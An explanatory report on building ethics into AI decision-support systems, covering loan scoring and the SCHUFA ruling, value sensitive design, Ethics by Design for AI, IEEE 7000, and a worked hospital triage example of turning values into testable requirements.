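# Ethics by Design for AI Decision Support: Helping Users While Keeping Them Responsible

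## What does it mean to build ethics into a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that gives information, ranks options or makes recommendations to a person who makes the decision. A hospital may use one to estimate which patients will get worse overnight, a welfare office to select applications for closer review, and a haulage firm to propose the day's delivery routes. Decision support has long been part of operational research, the mathematical study of how organisations plan and allocate resources. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) note in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that the field's methods have helped professional decision-makers since the first half of the twentieth century, and that its practitioners have questioned the ethics of their work since the 1960s.

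Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Ben Shneiderman, who was involved in the field's beginnings, recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that he learned experimental methods from a psychologist, Richard Mayer. He later added observation in natural settings, usability studies, and case studies that followed users at work for weeks. The field has conventionally focused on usability, functionality and security. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) urges its practitioners to take on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) as well, partly because AI engineers typically lack formal training in applying ethics to design and tend to treat ethical decisions as technical problems. Another reason to involve them is that many ethical questions about decision support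 depend on what people do with the advice, which nobody can determine by reading the code.

### Advice and automated decisions

A decision-support system informs a decision that a person still makes. Suppose a bank's software compares a car loan applicant's records with those of past borrowers and returns a score of 54 out of 100, where the bank regards anything under 60 as risky. If the software then sends out a refusal, the bank has automated the decision. If the software instead shows the same score to a loan officer with the rest of the file, it supports the officer's decision. The officer may know that the applicant started a better-paid job last month, and may lend anyway.

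Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) found that front-desk bank staff advise loan applicants, help them avoid input errors and forward some applications to risk analysts. They also found that the credit check often appears as a traffic light. A red light is officially only advice, but an officer who has three minutes per file, and whose manager wants a written defence of every loan granted against a red light, will probably soon reject every application marked red.

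The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar situation in Case C‑634/21 (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and passes them to lenders. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person consents or certain other conditions hold. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision and that any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent decision. The Court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

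The Court relied on the facts provided by the German court that had referred the case, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. According to that court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says the involvement of bank staff made no difference because they followed the score nearly every time. The ruling interprets data-protection law and leaves open who deserves blame for a bad refusal. Its test is still useful outside the law because it depends on how people use a score, not on what the vendor calls the product.

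### The people involved

The designer builds the system. In the loan example, the designers are the credit agency's analysts and programmers. The deployer, here the bank, puts the system to use and sets the conditions under which people work with it, including the three minutes per file. The user is the loan officer, who decides with the system's help. The affected person is the applicant, who is subject to the decision.

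Bellenguez and colleagues use different terms for nearly the same roles (analyst, client, decision-maker, subjects impacted) and add that the client and the decision-maker may be the same person. For example, a doctor who buys her own diagnostic app is both deployer and user. The affected person is the easiest to forget, because a designer starts by asking the decision-makers what they need.

Bellenguez and colleagues use a delivery route as their running example. A planner who works out the route by hand tries to keep the distance short but cannot examine every possibility, so some slack remains and the driver can adapt the day a little. An optimisation program given the same aim removes that slack. Analysts usually choose the classical objectives, shortest distance or least time, and much more rarely model where the driver would like to stop for lunch. The resulting working day may be harder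 than anyone intended. Bellenguez and colleagues ask whether the client demanded this or whether it came unintentionally from the objective function, the quantity that the program minimises or maximises. Either way, someone has decided how much the driver's lunch counts before the planner sees a proposed route.

### Two meanings of "ethics by design"

People who speak of building ethics into a system may have either of two quite different projects in mind.

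Building ethics into a decision-support system can mean that the team thinks about privacy, fairness or the user's freedom to disagree while it builds the system, and changes the system accordingly. In this approach, people do all the ethical thinking. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, uses "ethics by design" in this sense. Its ethics-by-design exercises put participants in the position of AI engineers. In RoboCab, an exercise about a self-driving taxi, participants trace ethical problems back to the design decisions behind them, select technical and organisational measures, and justify their choice.

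The other project is machine ethics, the attempt to give a system its own capacity for ethical reasoning or rule-following. Researchers had worked on it for more than a decade before a workshop in October 2017, *Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?*, debated it. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) use the phrase for methods that "endow autonomous agents with the capability to reason" about the ethical side of their decisions, or that guarantee that an agent's behaviour stays within given moral bounds. They contrast this with regulation, where laws and standards bind the people around the system. They argue that a system without ethical reasoning needs either a human supervisor who knows enough to intervene or an environment so controlled that no moral choice arises, such as a smart highway whose infrastructure controls the vehicles.

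Their central question is whether we can, and should, build "ethically-aware agents", and they answer it cautiously. They write that machines can only select among options that a programmer has supplied directly or through training, whereas people work through hard moral cases one at a time. This claim fits the rule-based agents of 2018 better than today's language models, which will produce an argument about almost any moral case. They expect machines to need explicit ethical reasoning only in special circumstances, such as when two principles conflict. They insist that accountability must remain with the people who designed, deployed or use the machine, a point that does not depend on the state of the technology.

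In 2018, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, the paper's first author, also distinguished three ways ethics relates to AI. *Thinking about ‘ethics’ in the ethics of AI* (Wong and Simon, 2020) describes them; the loan examples here are this report's own.

- Ethics *by* design is the technical integration of ethical reasoning into the behaviour of the system. The scoring software would itself detect that a refusal was unfair and withhold the recommendation.
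- Ethics *in* design covers the regulatory and engineering methods with which people analyse and evaluate the ethical implications of a system as it joins or replaces existing social structures. The team would compare scores across groups of applicants and watch loan officers use them.
- Ethics *for* design covers the codes of conduct, standards and certification that ensure the integrity of developers and users. A professional code might oblige the officer to read the file before signing.

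Dignum's labels differ from common usage. The RoboCab exercise uses "ethics by design" for what Dignum calls ethics *in* design. Some works combine the two projects. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes an "ethics-by-design" framework for the whole life of a system and lists several things to embed in it, including moral reasoning, risk assessment and accountability mechanisms.

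From here on, "ethics by design" means the development process, and "machine ethics" means trying to build a system that reasons or follows rules ethically. Decision support nearly requires this distinction. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes machine ethics as an ethics for machines as subjects, in contrast to the human use of machines as objects. A risk score is an object in this sense, because a loan officer uses it.

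Wong and Simon give another reason, using a decision-support example. Residents report road damage to the city council through an app, and an algorithm ranks the reports. If fewer people in poorer districts have smartphones, fewer reports come from there, and the ranking can widen the gap between rich and poor areas. Building moral reasoning into the algorithm would not help unless somebody had first noticed that the data underrepresented poorer districts.

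The two projects overlap in one respect. Gonzalo Génova, one of Dignum's co-authors, remarked at the 2017 workshop that a machine choosing between courses of action always follows some principle, explicit or implicit, so in a sense its designer has "taught" it ethics. The bank's cut-off of 60 is one such principle. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes such built-in ethics as an extension of the designers' ethics, and sometimes of the users'. That seems right, and it means that putting a moral rule into software does not make the software responsible for it.

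### From privacy by design to the European Parliament

The phrase "ethics by design" follows the older "privacy by design", in which engineers protect personal data from the start of a system's design instead of adding safeguards at the end. Researchers also had value sensitive design, a method for bringing human values into technical work, well before politicians took an interest in the ethics of AI.

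In *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), the European Parliament wanted those who develop and sell AI applications to "build in security and ethics at the outset". It added that they must accept legal liability for the quality of what they produce.

In 2019 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding, own-initiative resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics, by 572 votes to 54 with 45 abstentions. According to its summary of *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, Parliament demanded that any AI model deployed "should have ethics by design". The demand appears in the same sentence as a call for research investment and comes with no procedure for meeting it.

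The law firm White & Case compared the resolution's "ethical by design" technologies to privacy by design, and also highlighted its statement that "humans must always be ultimately responsible for decision-making". The 2017 text had placed responsibility mainly on the makers. The later statement can also cover them, but in an office where a program recommends a decision and a person signs it, the statement applies first to the person who signs.

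### When help replaces judgement

Bellenguez and colleagues define being responsible as being in charge of answering for a decision, whether by justifying it, amending it or bearing its consequences. They hold that an algorithm cannot be responsible, because it is not autonomous, voluntary or conscious in the philosophical sense. So the user remains responsible whatever help she receives. But they observe that a recommendation may replace all or part of the analysis, and not always openly.

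In the loan office, the two claims conflict. The officer sees a score of 54 and a red light, refuses the loan, and signs. When the applicant asks why, she can repeat the score, but she cannot tell him which facts produced it or whether they were the right ones to consider. She is also under more pressure to follow a red light than to override it, because she must explain herself if she lends and the borrower defaults, but nobody finds out if she refuses someone who would have repaid.

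The central difficulty of ethical decision support is that a system helps users by taking over some of their work, and part of that work is making judgments. A user who no longer makes those judgments can still be answerable for a decision she hardly made. Some philosophers fear that this creates a responsibility gap, where the victim of a harm seems to be owed an answer but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

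Telling the officer to think harder may not be enough. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which human-resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system programmed for fairness as one that was not. Programming the system for fairness did reduce gender bias, but the Lab concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a working bank. Burmeister, Kettemann and Schulz (2025), who studied consumer lending, point out that regulators increasingly rely on a "human in the loop" although there is little evidence about the real conditions in which these people make decisions.

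The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, places part of the responsibility on organisations that deploy these systems. It says they should give overseers enough time and adequate training, and should not use human oversight as a fallback for responsibility when a system fails.

A bank could also remove the score and leave the whole judgement to the officer, but it would lose whatever the score did well, including the reduction in bias that a fair system can bring. Shneiderman would keep the tool and demand more of its designers. He writes that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what happens, "because they, not the machines, are responsible". On that view, the officer's signature also creates duties for the agency and the bank, which must give her a display that shows what the score is based on and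 enough time to disagree with it.

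## How do designers turn values into requirements?

A bank that accepts a duty to give its loan officers enough time and a useful display still has to tell its programmers what to build, and "enough time" is too vague to carry out or check. Designers therefore work from values to norms to requirements. A value is something that people hold to be good or important, such as privacy. A norm is a rule for how people or systems ought to behave if they take that value seriously. A requirement is something the software or the organisation has to do, described precisely enough that somebody can check whether it does.

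In an invented example, a hospital buys a tool for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The tool takes a new patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and recommends a level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The user is a triage nurse, who decides on the level. The hospital is the deployer and the patient is the affected person. The hospital wants the nurse to be able to contest the recommendation, but nobody has yet said what that means.

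### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing value sensitive design at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Designers who follow it consider both direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. The patient is an indirect stakeholder in the triage tool and has the most to lose from it.

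The team carries out three kinds of investigation and moves back and forth between them.

- **Conceptual.** The team works out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what the words mean. "Contest" could mean changing the level for the patient at the desk. It could also mean telling someone that the tool is wrong, so that it gets the next patient right. An override button does nothing for the next patient.
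- **Empirical.** The team studies what people value and do, with interviews, surveys and observation. A researcher who watched the nurses might discover that they already contest the tool, by typing in a faster pulse than they measured.
- **Technical.** The team examines how existing technology helps or hinders the values, or designs something that supports them better. Perhaps the present software demands a doctor's password before anyone can change a level, which would explain the false pulses.

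The team would also return to conceptual work after finding the false pulses, because honest medical records are now one of the values at stake. Friedman and David Hendry describe seventeen methods for these investigations in their 2019 book on the approach. One is the value scenario, a short story about the technology after years of widespread use. The team writes it to find effects that a two-week trial would miss.

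This leaves designers a lot of freedom. A team can do every investigation well and still have no agreed way to turn its findings into requirements.

### Ethics by Design for AI

Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow think it is more effective to give engineers defined tasks than to ask them to do philosophy. They developed their method, Ethics by Design for AI, through two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA. It became the basis of guidance for AI projects seeking money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which recommends the method but does not require it.

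The method begins with six values: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with human oversight. Each value has general design requirements. Transparency, for example, requires that people be able to audit, query, dispute or seek to change what the system does. The team turns these requirements into specific ones for its own system, and then into tasks for each of six phases of development. For the triage tool, the tasks might be as follows.

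1. **Objectives.** The team checks the purpose of the tool against the six values. If the hospital's aim were to take the decision away from nurses, the project should stop or change here.
2. **Requirements.** "The nurse can dispute the level" goes on the same list as speed and reliability, and the team plans the staff and documents it will need.
3. **High-level design.** The designers make room for disagreement, for instance a record that holds both the tool's level and the nurse's.
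4. **Data collection and preparation.** The team treats its data as biased or incomplete until tests show otherwise. Old triage records with invented pulses would be a problem at this point.
5. **Detailed design and development.** Programmers build the feature and document what they did.
6. **Testing and evaluation.** The team tries the tool with users. It handles an unmet ethical requirement like any other bug.

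The full method has 63 tasks, which specify what a team must accomplish but not how, because a method meant for every AI system can't cover the details of a particular use such as triage. Brey and Dainow also separate routine issues, such as biased data, from special issues that arise only in a particular project. They think tasks suit the routine issues and recommend that an ethicist and the team look for the special ones together early on.

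### IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published its standard 7000 in 2021 after five years of work, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. Value-based engineering is the method for putting the standard into practice. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) described the method before the standard was published and set out 14 process requirements and 20 recommendations.

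Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, credit value sensitive design with over 200 case studies but complain that it never produced a process companies could follow consistently. Their own process is meant to make each value traceable to the part of the system that serves it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group throughout, so this is an insider's account.

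A Value Lead, someone who knows both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the work but is not "the person in charge of ethics". The team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory.

- From utilitarianism: which values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- From virtue ethics: what would it do in the long run to the character of the people it affects?
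- From duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does the system touch that they would want to preserve in society?

Where a culture has a further ethical tradition of its own, the standard encourages a fourth question from that tradition.

Stakeholders answer these questions before they see any official list of values, because a list may narrow what they notice. Spiekermann and Winkler support this with an exercise at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, in which students analysed a system that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. A group that had read a list of principles named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers. They identified "helpfulness", since the customers wanted staff to find them quickly. Because the second group both skipped the list and visited the shop, the exercise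 is stronger evidence for visiting than for skipping the list.

The team then sorts the answers into core values, value qualities and value dispositions. A core value is something worth having for its own sake, such as helpfulness. A value quality is a specific form the core value takes, such as quick access to a sales assistant. A value disposition is the system feature that makes that quality possible, such as a big green help button. Stakeholders rarely describe a value completely, so the team fills in missing qualities from law and philosophy.

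After ranking the core values, the team converts each pair of core value and value quality into an ethical value requirement and records it in a Value Register. For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that a layperson can immediately find and understand the information. Ideally, the entry includes a testable threshold. Some entries require no programming. For example, the shop must employ enough staff to answer the green button for it to be useful.

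### The triage tool, from value to test

The hospital can now define what "the user can contest the recommendation" means. The thresholds below are examples, and a real team would have to justify its own.

| Stage | For the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Value | The nurse's professional judgement, which protects the patient when the tool is wrong |
| Norm | A nurse who disagrees with a level ought to be able to act on the disagreement and get an answer to it |
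| Software requirement | The nurse can change the level on the screen that shows it, without anyone's permission, and the new level immediately sets the patient's place in the queue |
| Test | In a simulated shift, at least 19 of 20 nurses change a level within ten seconds, and the queue follows every change |
| Organisational requirement | A named senior doctor answers every objection that a nurse marks for review |
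| Test | An audit of three months of objections finds a written answer to each within seven days |

The norm covers both acting and getting an answer because the designers found two meanings of "contest" during the conceptual work. A team that skipped that work would probably have built the button without a way to get an answer.

A tool can pass both tests and still not work for nurses in practice. If twenty nurses change a level when the tester tells them to, that shows the button works, but not that they would notice a wrong level on a busy night or dare to change it. A better test is to include some wrong recommendations in the simulated shift and count how many the nurses correct. The hospital should also make sure that managers do not count overrides against a nurse at her yearly appraisal, because no screen design would make up for that. Some values cannot be turned into testable requirements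 at all, and even in this case the test covers only part of the norm, which covers only part of the value.

Because the requirement gives the button only to the "user", a patient who feels sicker than a level 4 rating suggests cannot use it to object. Her right to object needs its own requirement, such as having the nurse reassess any patient who asks.

### When two values conflict

The tool gives two patients with the same age, symptoms and readings the same level. An override lets a nurse act on signs the tool has no field for, such as a grey face or slurred speech. It also lets a nurse who takes some patients' pain less seriously move those patients down the queue. Relying on nurses' judgement therefore conflicts with treating patients equally, and every line of the table above favours judgement.

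Value sensitive design includes a procedure called value dams and flows. The team first discards any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects, then prefers those that many find appealing. If a few patient representatives strongly objected to letting a nurse lower a level alone, the team would discard that option even if it were popular with staff. The procedure protects minorities only if the team includes them among the stakeholders it consults.

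Brey and Dainow largely let the organisation decide what a value means for its own system. A team that expects to fail to meet an ethical requirement must justify this in writing during high-level design.

In value-based engineering, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. The criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking by their own principles. The ranking also takes account of existing laws and human-rights agreements. In the fashion shop, these could place privacy above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law, whatever the customers said. Ranking values seems to involve trading them off, although Spiekermann and Winkler say that the process does not treat core values as trade-offs.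 A ranking is also imprecise, because "privacy before helpfulness" does not specify how long the shop may keep a customer's location after she has pressed the green button.

The organisation that builds or buys the system usually settles the conflict, within limits set by law. Good design can reduce the conflict. For example, the hospital might let any nurse raise a patient's urgency level alone but require a second nurse's agreement to lower it. This limits the harm a prejudiced nurse can do while still letting a worried nurse act at once. However, more patients end up in the urgent group, and others wait longer. Someone with the authority to accept those longer waits, probably the clinical director, should be named as responsible for the decision.

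### What happens when practitioners use such methods

Most of the evidence concerns what people think of during the design process. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, across three case studies, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, innovation management students found 54 distinct ways the platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. The questions evidently make people think broadly, but these counts do not show whether patients fare better with a product based on such a list.

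Other researchers have studied the stage before requirements exist, when a company chooses which idea to build. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) divided 15 professionals with experience of AI innovation into four teams. The teams played colleagues at a fictional education company and judged six ideas in a 90-minute online workshop. Each person rated an idea as high, medium or low on 15 questions about topics such as revenue, data quality, cost and harm. The team then placed the idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

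All four teams rated the same two ideas, both decision-support systems, as high risk and low benefit. One would grade teachers using classroom video, test scores and student evaluations. The other would monitor pupils' faces, posture and lips during exams and flag possible cheating to a supervisor. The teams generally preferred a career adviser for students and a programming tutor that explains concepts without giving away the code.

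The recruitment material had not mentioned ethics, so the participants had not signed up out of an interest in it. But several of the 15 questions were explicitly about harm or bias, and Jung and colleagues drew on a database of AI incidents to choose the high-risk ideas, so agreement on those two was perhaps not very hard to reach. With the merely doubtful ideas, the teams settled quickly on the risks but argued at length about the benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" For example, an essay-scoring system would help teachers, who would not be paying for it. One participant proposed turning it into a companion that offers teachers sample essays for comparison instead of scoring the essays directly.

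Participants unexpectedly praised the one-page card that described each idea. The card lists who pays for the service, who uses it, who provides it and whom it affects. For the teacher-grading system, these are the school district, the administrators, an education technology company and the teachers. Listing the teachers made them hard to overlook. A hospital could fill in a card for its triage tool in an afternoon.

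*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for the same early stage. It contains a library of eight things AI can do, such as detect or forecast, and 24 cards about values and harms. A later version added a blank chart on which designers set two values against each other. Thirty designers watched videos of the first version. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated its usefulness 6.47 on average and their likelihood of adopting it 5.57. Twenty-six hesitated because they would have to leave the software they normally use.

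The first version also had a slider for scoring each value. Twenty-one of the thirty designers questioned it, and one asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. Requirements can have the same problem. A number helps when it measures something, like the seconds a nurse needs to change a level, but a score for trust isn't a measurement, even though it looks like one.

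Twelve other designers then used the new version in sessions of about 90 minutes. One had sketched a study app that suggests a break whenever it detects stress. The designer put the autonomy card beside another card, saw that the app was taking a choice away from the student, and restructured the whole concept. Eleven of the twelve came up with specific features only after working with the cards.

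Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who reached the harm cards in the first ten minutes made more substantial revisions than those who reached them later, averaging 3.26 against 1.84. This result deserves little weight because the designers moved through the material as they liked, so the more reflective ones may have reached the harm cards sooner. The averages are also odd, since no group of twelve or fewer people could produce either figure from whole numbers of revisions. No one designed without the toolkit for comparison, so although the sessions are good evidence that designers can change their minds while using the cards, they are weak evidence of how much the cards contributed.

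Time is another obstacle. Brey and Dainow's guidance runs to about 30 pages, and they expect some developers to find it cumbersome. They answer that a project may take several person-years, so half a percent of that time could amount to weeks or even months of ethical work. This estimate is too high, since half a percent of five person-years is only a little over a week. Their argument that a team has to learn the method only once is more convincing.

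### What people choose when they cannot have everything

A team that cannot serve every value equally might ask the public which ones matter most. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined an AI system involved in their medical treatment, loan application or education, then made eleven choices between pairs of systems. Each system displayed four of eleven ethical principles, in random combinations, so the choices showed which principles people would give up for others.

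The basic statistical model gives each principle a weight and adds up the weights of a system to get its appeal, *V*. The probability that someone chooses system A over system B is then

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

Privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Freedom and autonomy came ninth (0.049), ahead of only sustainability and solidarity. These differences have only a small effect on predicted choices. If two systems are alike except that one offers privacy and the other offers autonomy, the formula predicts that about 54 people in 100 would choose the one with privacy.

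The order also depends on the situation. People gave more weight to avoiding harm in the medical version, and fairness came first for loans. Participants in China gave privacy and avoiding harm much less weight than average, and Australians gave them more. When Carroll and colleagues sorted the participants by their pattern of choices, the largest group, 47 percent, showed hardly any preference except a slight one for responsibility. The researchers label this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee such systems. That is possible, but people who found eleven rounds of abstract choices tedious might produce a similar pattern.

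The study's participants are called users, but they imagined themselves as patients, borrowers and students, who are the affected persons in decision support. The nurses and loan officers who would use the system did not take part. A low rank for autonomy among patients therefore doesn't justify removing the nurse's override, especially since patients who care about avoiding harm may depend on it. The participants also only stated their preferences, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people who say they value privacy often keep using services that put it at risk.

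### Who decides which values are right?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers of a health system can appropriately give sustainability and solidarity a lower priority because users care less about them. This shows how easily designers can slip from finding out what people value to using the results to decide what is valuable. A data centre's power consumption, for example, affects people who will never use the health system and whom nobody surveyed.

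Manders-Huits, a critic of value sensitive design, argued that if values are whatever a person or group considers important in life, designers will confuse preferences with moral values. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the difficulty with two assistants. In 2017, when a user in the United States told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad", it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The Russian company Yandex's assistant replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The first answer favours compassion and the second toughness, and customers surveyed in the two countries might well endorse both.

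Friedman and Hendry reply that value sensitive design is now committed to at least human well-being, justice and dignity. Brey and Dainow point out that their six values, many of which also appear in human-rights law, have broad agreement among governments and international bodies, and that a team may add others. Value-based engineering relies on its three moral theories and on the law.

These replies rule out some bad answers. A hospital that uses any of the methods honestly cannot conclude that patients' dignity doesn't matter. The methods help much less when values that everyone accepts conflict. In the dispute over overrides, the nurse who wants to move a grey-faced patient up the queue and the manager who wants identical levels for identical readings can both appeal to fairness. The three moral theories may also disagree, and then the hospital has to rely on the executives' ranking.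 The methods do provide a record of who decided and on what grounds, which a patient's family could later challenge.

### Who gets invited?

The deployer or designer usually draws up the list of stakeholders, and both have an interest in the result. For a triage tool, they can easily invite nurses, doctors and a patients' association. It is much harder to include patients who arrived unconscious, spoke no English or gave up and went home, and the tool may work worst for them.

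All three methods include steps meant to correct for this. Value sensitive design has exercises for finding excluded stakeholders. Brey and Dainow want outsiders involved from the first phase. Under the IEEE standard, an organisation should include a wide group. Spiekermann and Winkler say the discussion should meet standards like those of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and equal debate. When the hospital convenes the meeting and its executives then rank the results, the process falls well short of that.

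Even designers may have little say in what gets built. Most participants in the workshops of Jung and colleagues took no part in deciding what new products their employers should make. The few who did, such as product managers, said that board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. A method that ends in a recommendation to board members or investors can therefore fail even when the team applies it well. Value-based engineering holds that an organisation should be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical problems. This principle is easy to accept until a project is at stake. A funder or a hospital's purchasing department could press organisations to follow it by asking to see the Value Register before paying.

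### Needs and the good

Suppose the hospital invites everyone, and the nurses say they need fewer clicks, faster screens and no more passwords. Human-centred design has been the dominant approach in digital products since Don Norman's work at the University of California, San Diego, in the 1980s. It would take these needs seriously. Its practitioners study users closely, build prototypes and test them until the product is useful, understandable and pleasant.

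Hernández-Ramírez (2020), in *The Meaning of ‘Good Design’ in the Age of Smart Automation*, argues that a product can pass all these tests and still make people's lives worse. He objects that human-centred design treats technology as a neutral means of meeting needs people already have, when those needs do not exist independently of the technology. Social media, for example, created kinds of social relations that its makers had not originally intended, and people then formed goals within them. He draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that technologies mediate between people and their world and so help to shape both. Designers who try to satisfy users' needs therefore also change what those users will need.

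The triage tool could do this to the nurses. In the first month, they need a quick way to overrule it. Two years later, nurses who have rarely assessed a patient without the tool may need its recommendation and have little use for the override. Satisfaction surveys might not reveal this change, because the nurses could be highly satisfied throughout.

Hernández-Ramírez wants designers to first ask why a process should be automated at all, and to focus on what could go wrong. He would accept a system that sometimes obstructs the user, and he wants it to make its limitations clear. He thinks designers should act as gatekeepers who protect people from harmful technology, as well as making technology easy to use.

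A designer who overrides nurses' stated needs for their own good risks being paternalistic. Nurses know more about triage than designers do, so the designer may be wrong about what is good for them. Hernández-Ramírez calls his principles rough sketches and offers no test for telling a user's good from a designer's opinion of it. Human-centred design also has a partial defence, because its practitioners observe people as well as interview them. They may notice a loss of skill that no nurse has mentioned, but only if they are looking for it and are still observing after two years.

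The virtue question in IEEE 7000 comes closest of any step in the three methods to meeting his concern, because it is about how a system will affect people's character in the long run. It can also lead to a requirement that the nurses would probably not have asked for. For example, the hospital could have each nurse assess some patients every month before seeing the tool's level, and track whether her own assessments get worse.

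## How much of ethics can be written as a specification?

A hospital can specify that a nurse must be able to change a triage level within ten seconds, and a tester with a stopwatch can check it. It is much harder to specify when she ought to change the level. People who doubt that ethics fits into a specification, a set of such testable requirements, often say that ethics "is not computable", by which they can mean at least four things:

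- Ethical theories conflict, so nobody knows which one to program.
- Rules cannot foresee every case.
- Some reasonable criteria contradict one another, so no system can meet them all.
- Producing the right output is different from acting for moral reasons.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and the claims call for different responses. More discussion might settle a conflict between theories, for example, but it cannot make contradictory criteria compatible.

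Computer scientists use "computable" in a stricter sense. A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the correct answer in every instance after a finite number of steps. At least one moral question is not computable. *Do androids dream of being good people?* (Génova et al., 2023) cites a proof that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Decision support rarely needs anything so general. A program that checks a finished delivery plan for a lunch break only has to go through a list of stops and times, which takes a fraction of a second.

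### Ethical theories conflict

Most work in machine ethics has drawn on duty ethics or utilitarianism. Génova and colleagues think this is because a list of duties resembles a program and utilitarianism resembles a cost-benefit calculation, whereas virtue ethics is about being a good person, which is hard to write as either. A designer who wants to program the correct theory therefore has to choose between rival theories that philosophers have not reconciled.

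Suppose a delivery firm has two plans for tomorrow. One delivers every parcel by five o'clock but leaves the driver no time for lunch. The other includes a lunch break but leaves six customers waiting until the next morning. A utilitarian would weigh the customers' inconvenience against the driver's hunger and tiredness, and could favour either plan depending on which is greater. A follower of Kant would ask whether the firm is using the driver merely as a means. Bellenguez and colleagues repeat a similar objection to operational research in general: building a model around the decision-maker's goals risks treating everyone else as a means to those goals. A virtue ethicist would ask what a considerate employer would do.

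This disagreement does not make ethics uncomputable. If the theories were precise enough, a programmer could write a program for each, and the argument would be about which program to use. Economists similarly disagree about how to measure poverty, but a computer can calculate all the rival measures.

The theories also agree on a lot. All of them rule out a plan that keeps the driver at the wheel until he is likely to fall asleep. Salo-Pöntinen (2021), in *AI Ethics*, considers it misleading to treat applied ethics as merely applying an existing theory to a practical problem, because such theories aim to be universal and may offer little help in a particular context.

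The European Commission's expert group on AI avoided choosing an ethical theory in its 2019 guidelines. As Wong and Simon point out, the guidelines use "mid-level" principles, such as fairness and the prevention of harm, which people still have to interpret and rank. The designer has to decide whether a missed lunch matters more than six late parcels before the program can choose a plan. Bellenguez and colleagues see a risk that everyone will adopt whichever definition of a principle is easiest for them.

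Because ethical theories conflict, no one can write a specification that every reasonable person must accept, but a firm can still write one it is prepared to defend to its drivers.

### Rules cannot foresee every case

An algorithm normally gives the same recommendation whenever it receives the same input. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that its designers must therefore fix the rules long before anyone uses it. For a routing program, they decide which facts it will receive, such as addresses and opening hours, and what makes one route better than another. They can consider ethics at this stage only in general terms, because they do not know who will be driving on a given day.

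The planner who uses the program knows things about the drivers that it doesn't record. In a hypothetical case, a driver's wife has just gone into hospital, so the planner gives him the round that ends nearest to it, although this adds eleven kilometres to the day's total. The program has no field for sick relatives, and the driver would never have asked for the change.

Bellenguez and colleagues credit professional users with something like practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense, the capacity, learned through experience, to see what a particular situation calls for. The planner has dealt with borderline cases before, listened to drivers' complaints and tried different remedies, so she can often tell what a change will do to a driver's day.

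The designers should interview her and write down what she knows, but they would not get all of it. She has never put much of it into words, and any description of a job, even her own, leaves out part of the work. The same program may also serve hundreds of planners who disagree with one another, including some the firm has not yet hired. Designers deal with this by consulting a pilot group or inventing typical users, so they miss many of the differences between depots. Other relevant facts are hard to record at all, such as a driver's loneliness or the feeling that one colleague always gets the easy round.

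Designers also tend to see the problems they already know how to solve. Bellenguez and colleagues retell an example from Russell Ackoff, an operational researcher, in which analysts worked out an optimal scheme of money rewards for a group of workers. The workers rejected it, and conflict followed. A scheme that rewarded them with free time satisfied everybody. The analysts had assumed that compensation meant money. In this case, the workers' preference for free time was easy to write down once somebody had found out about it.

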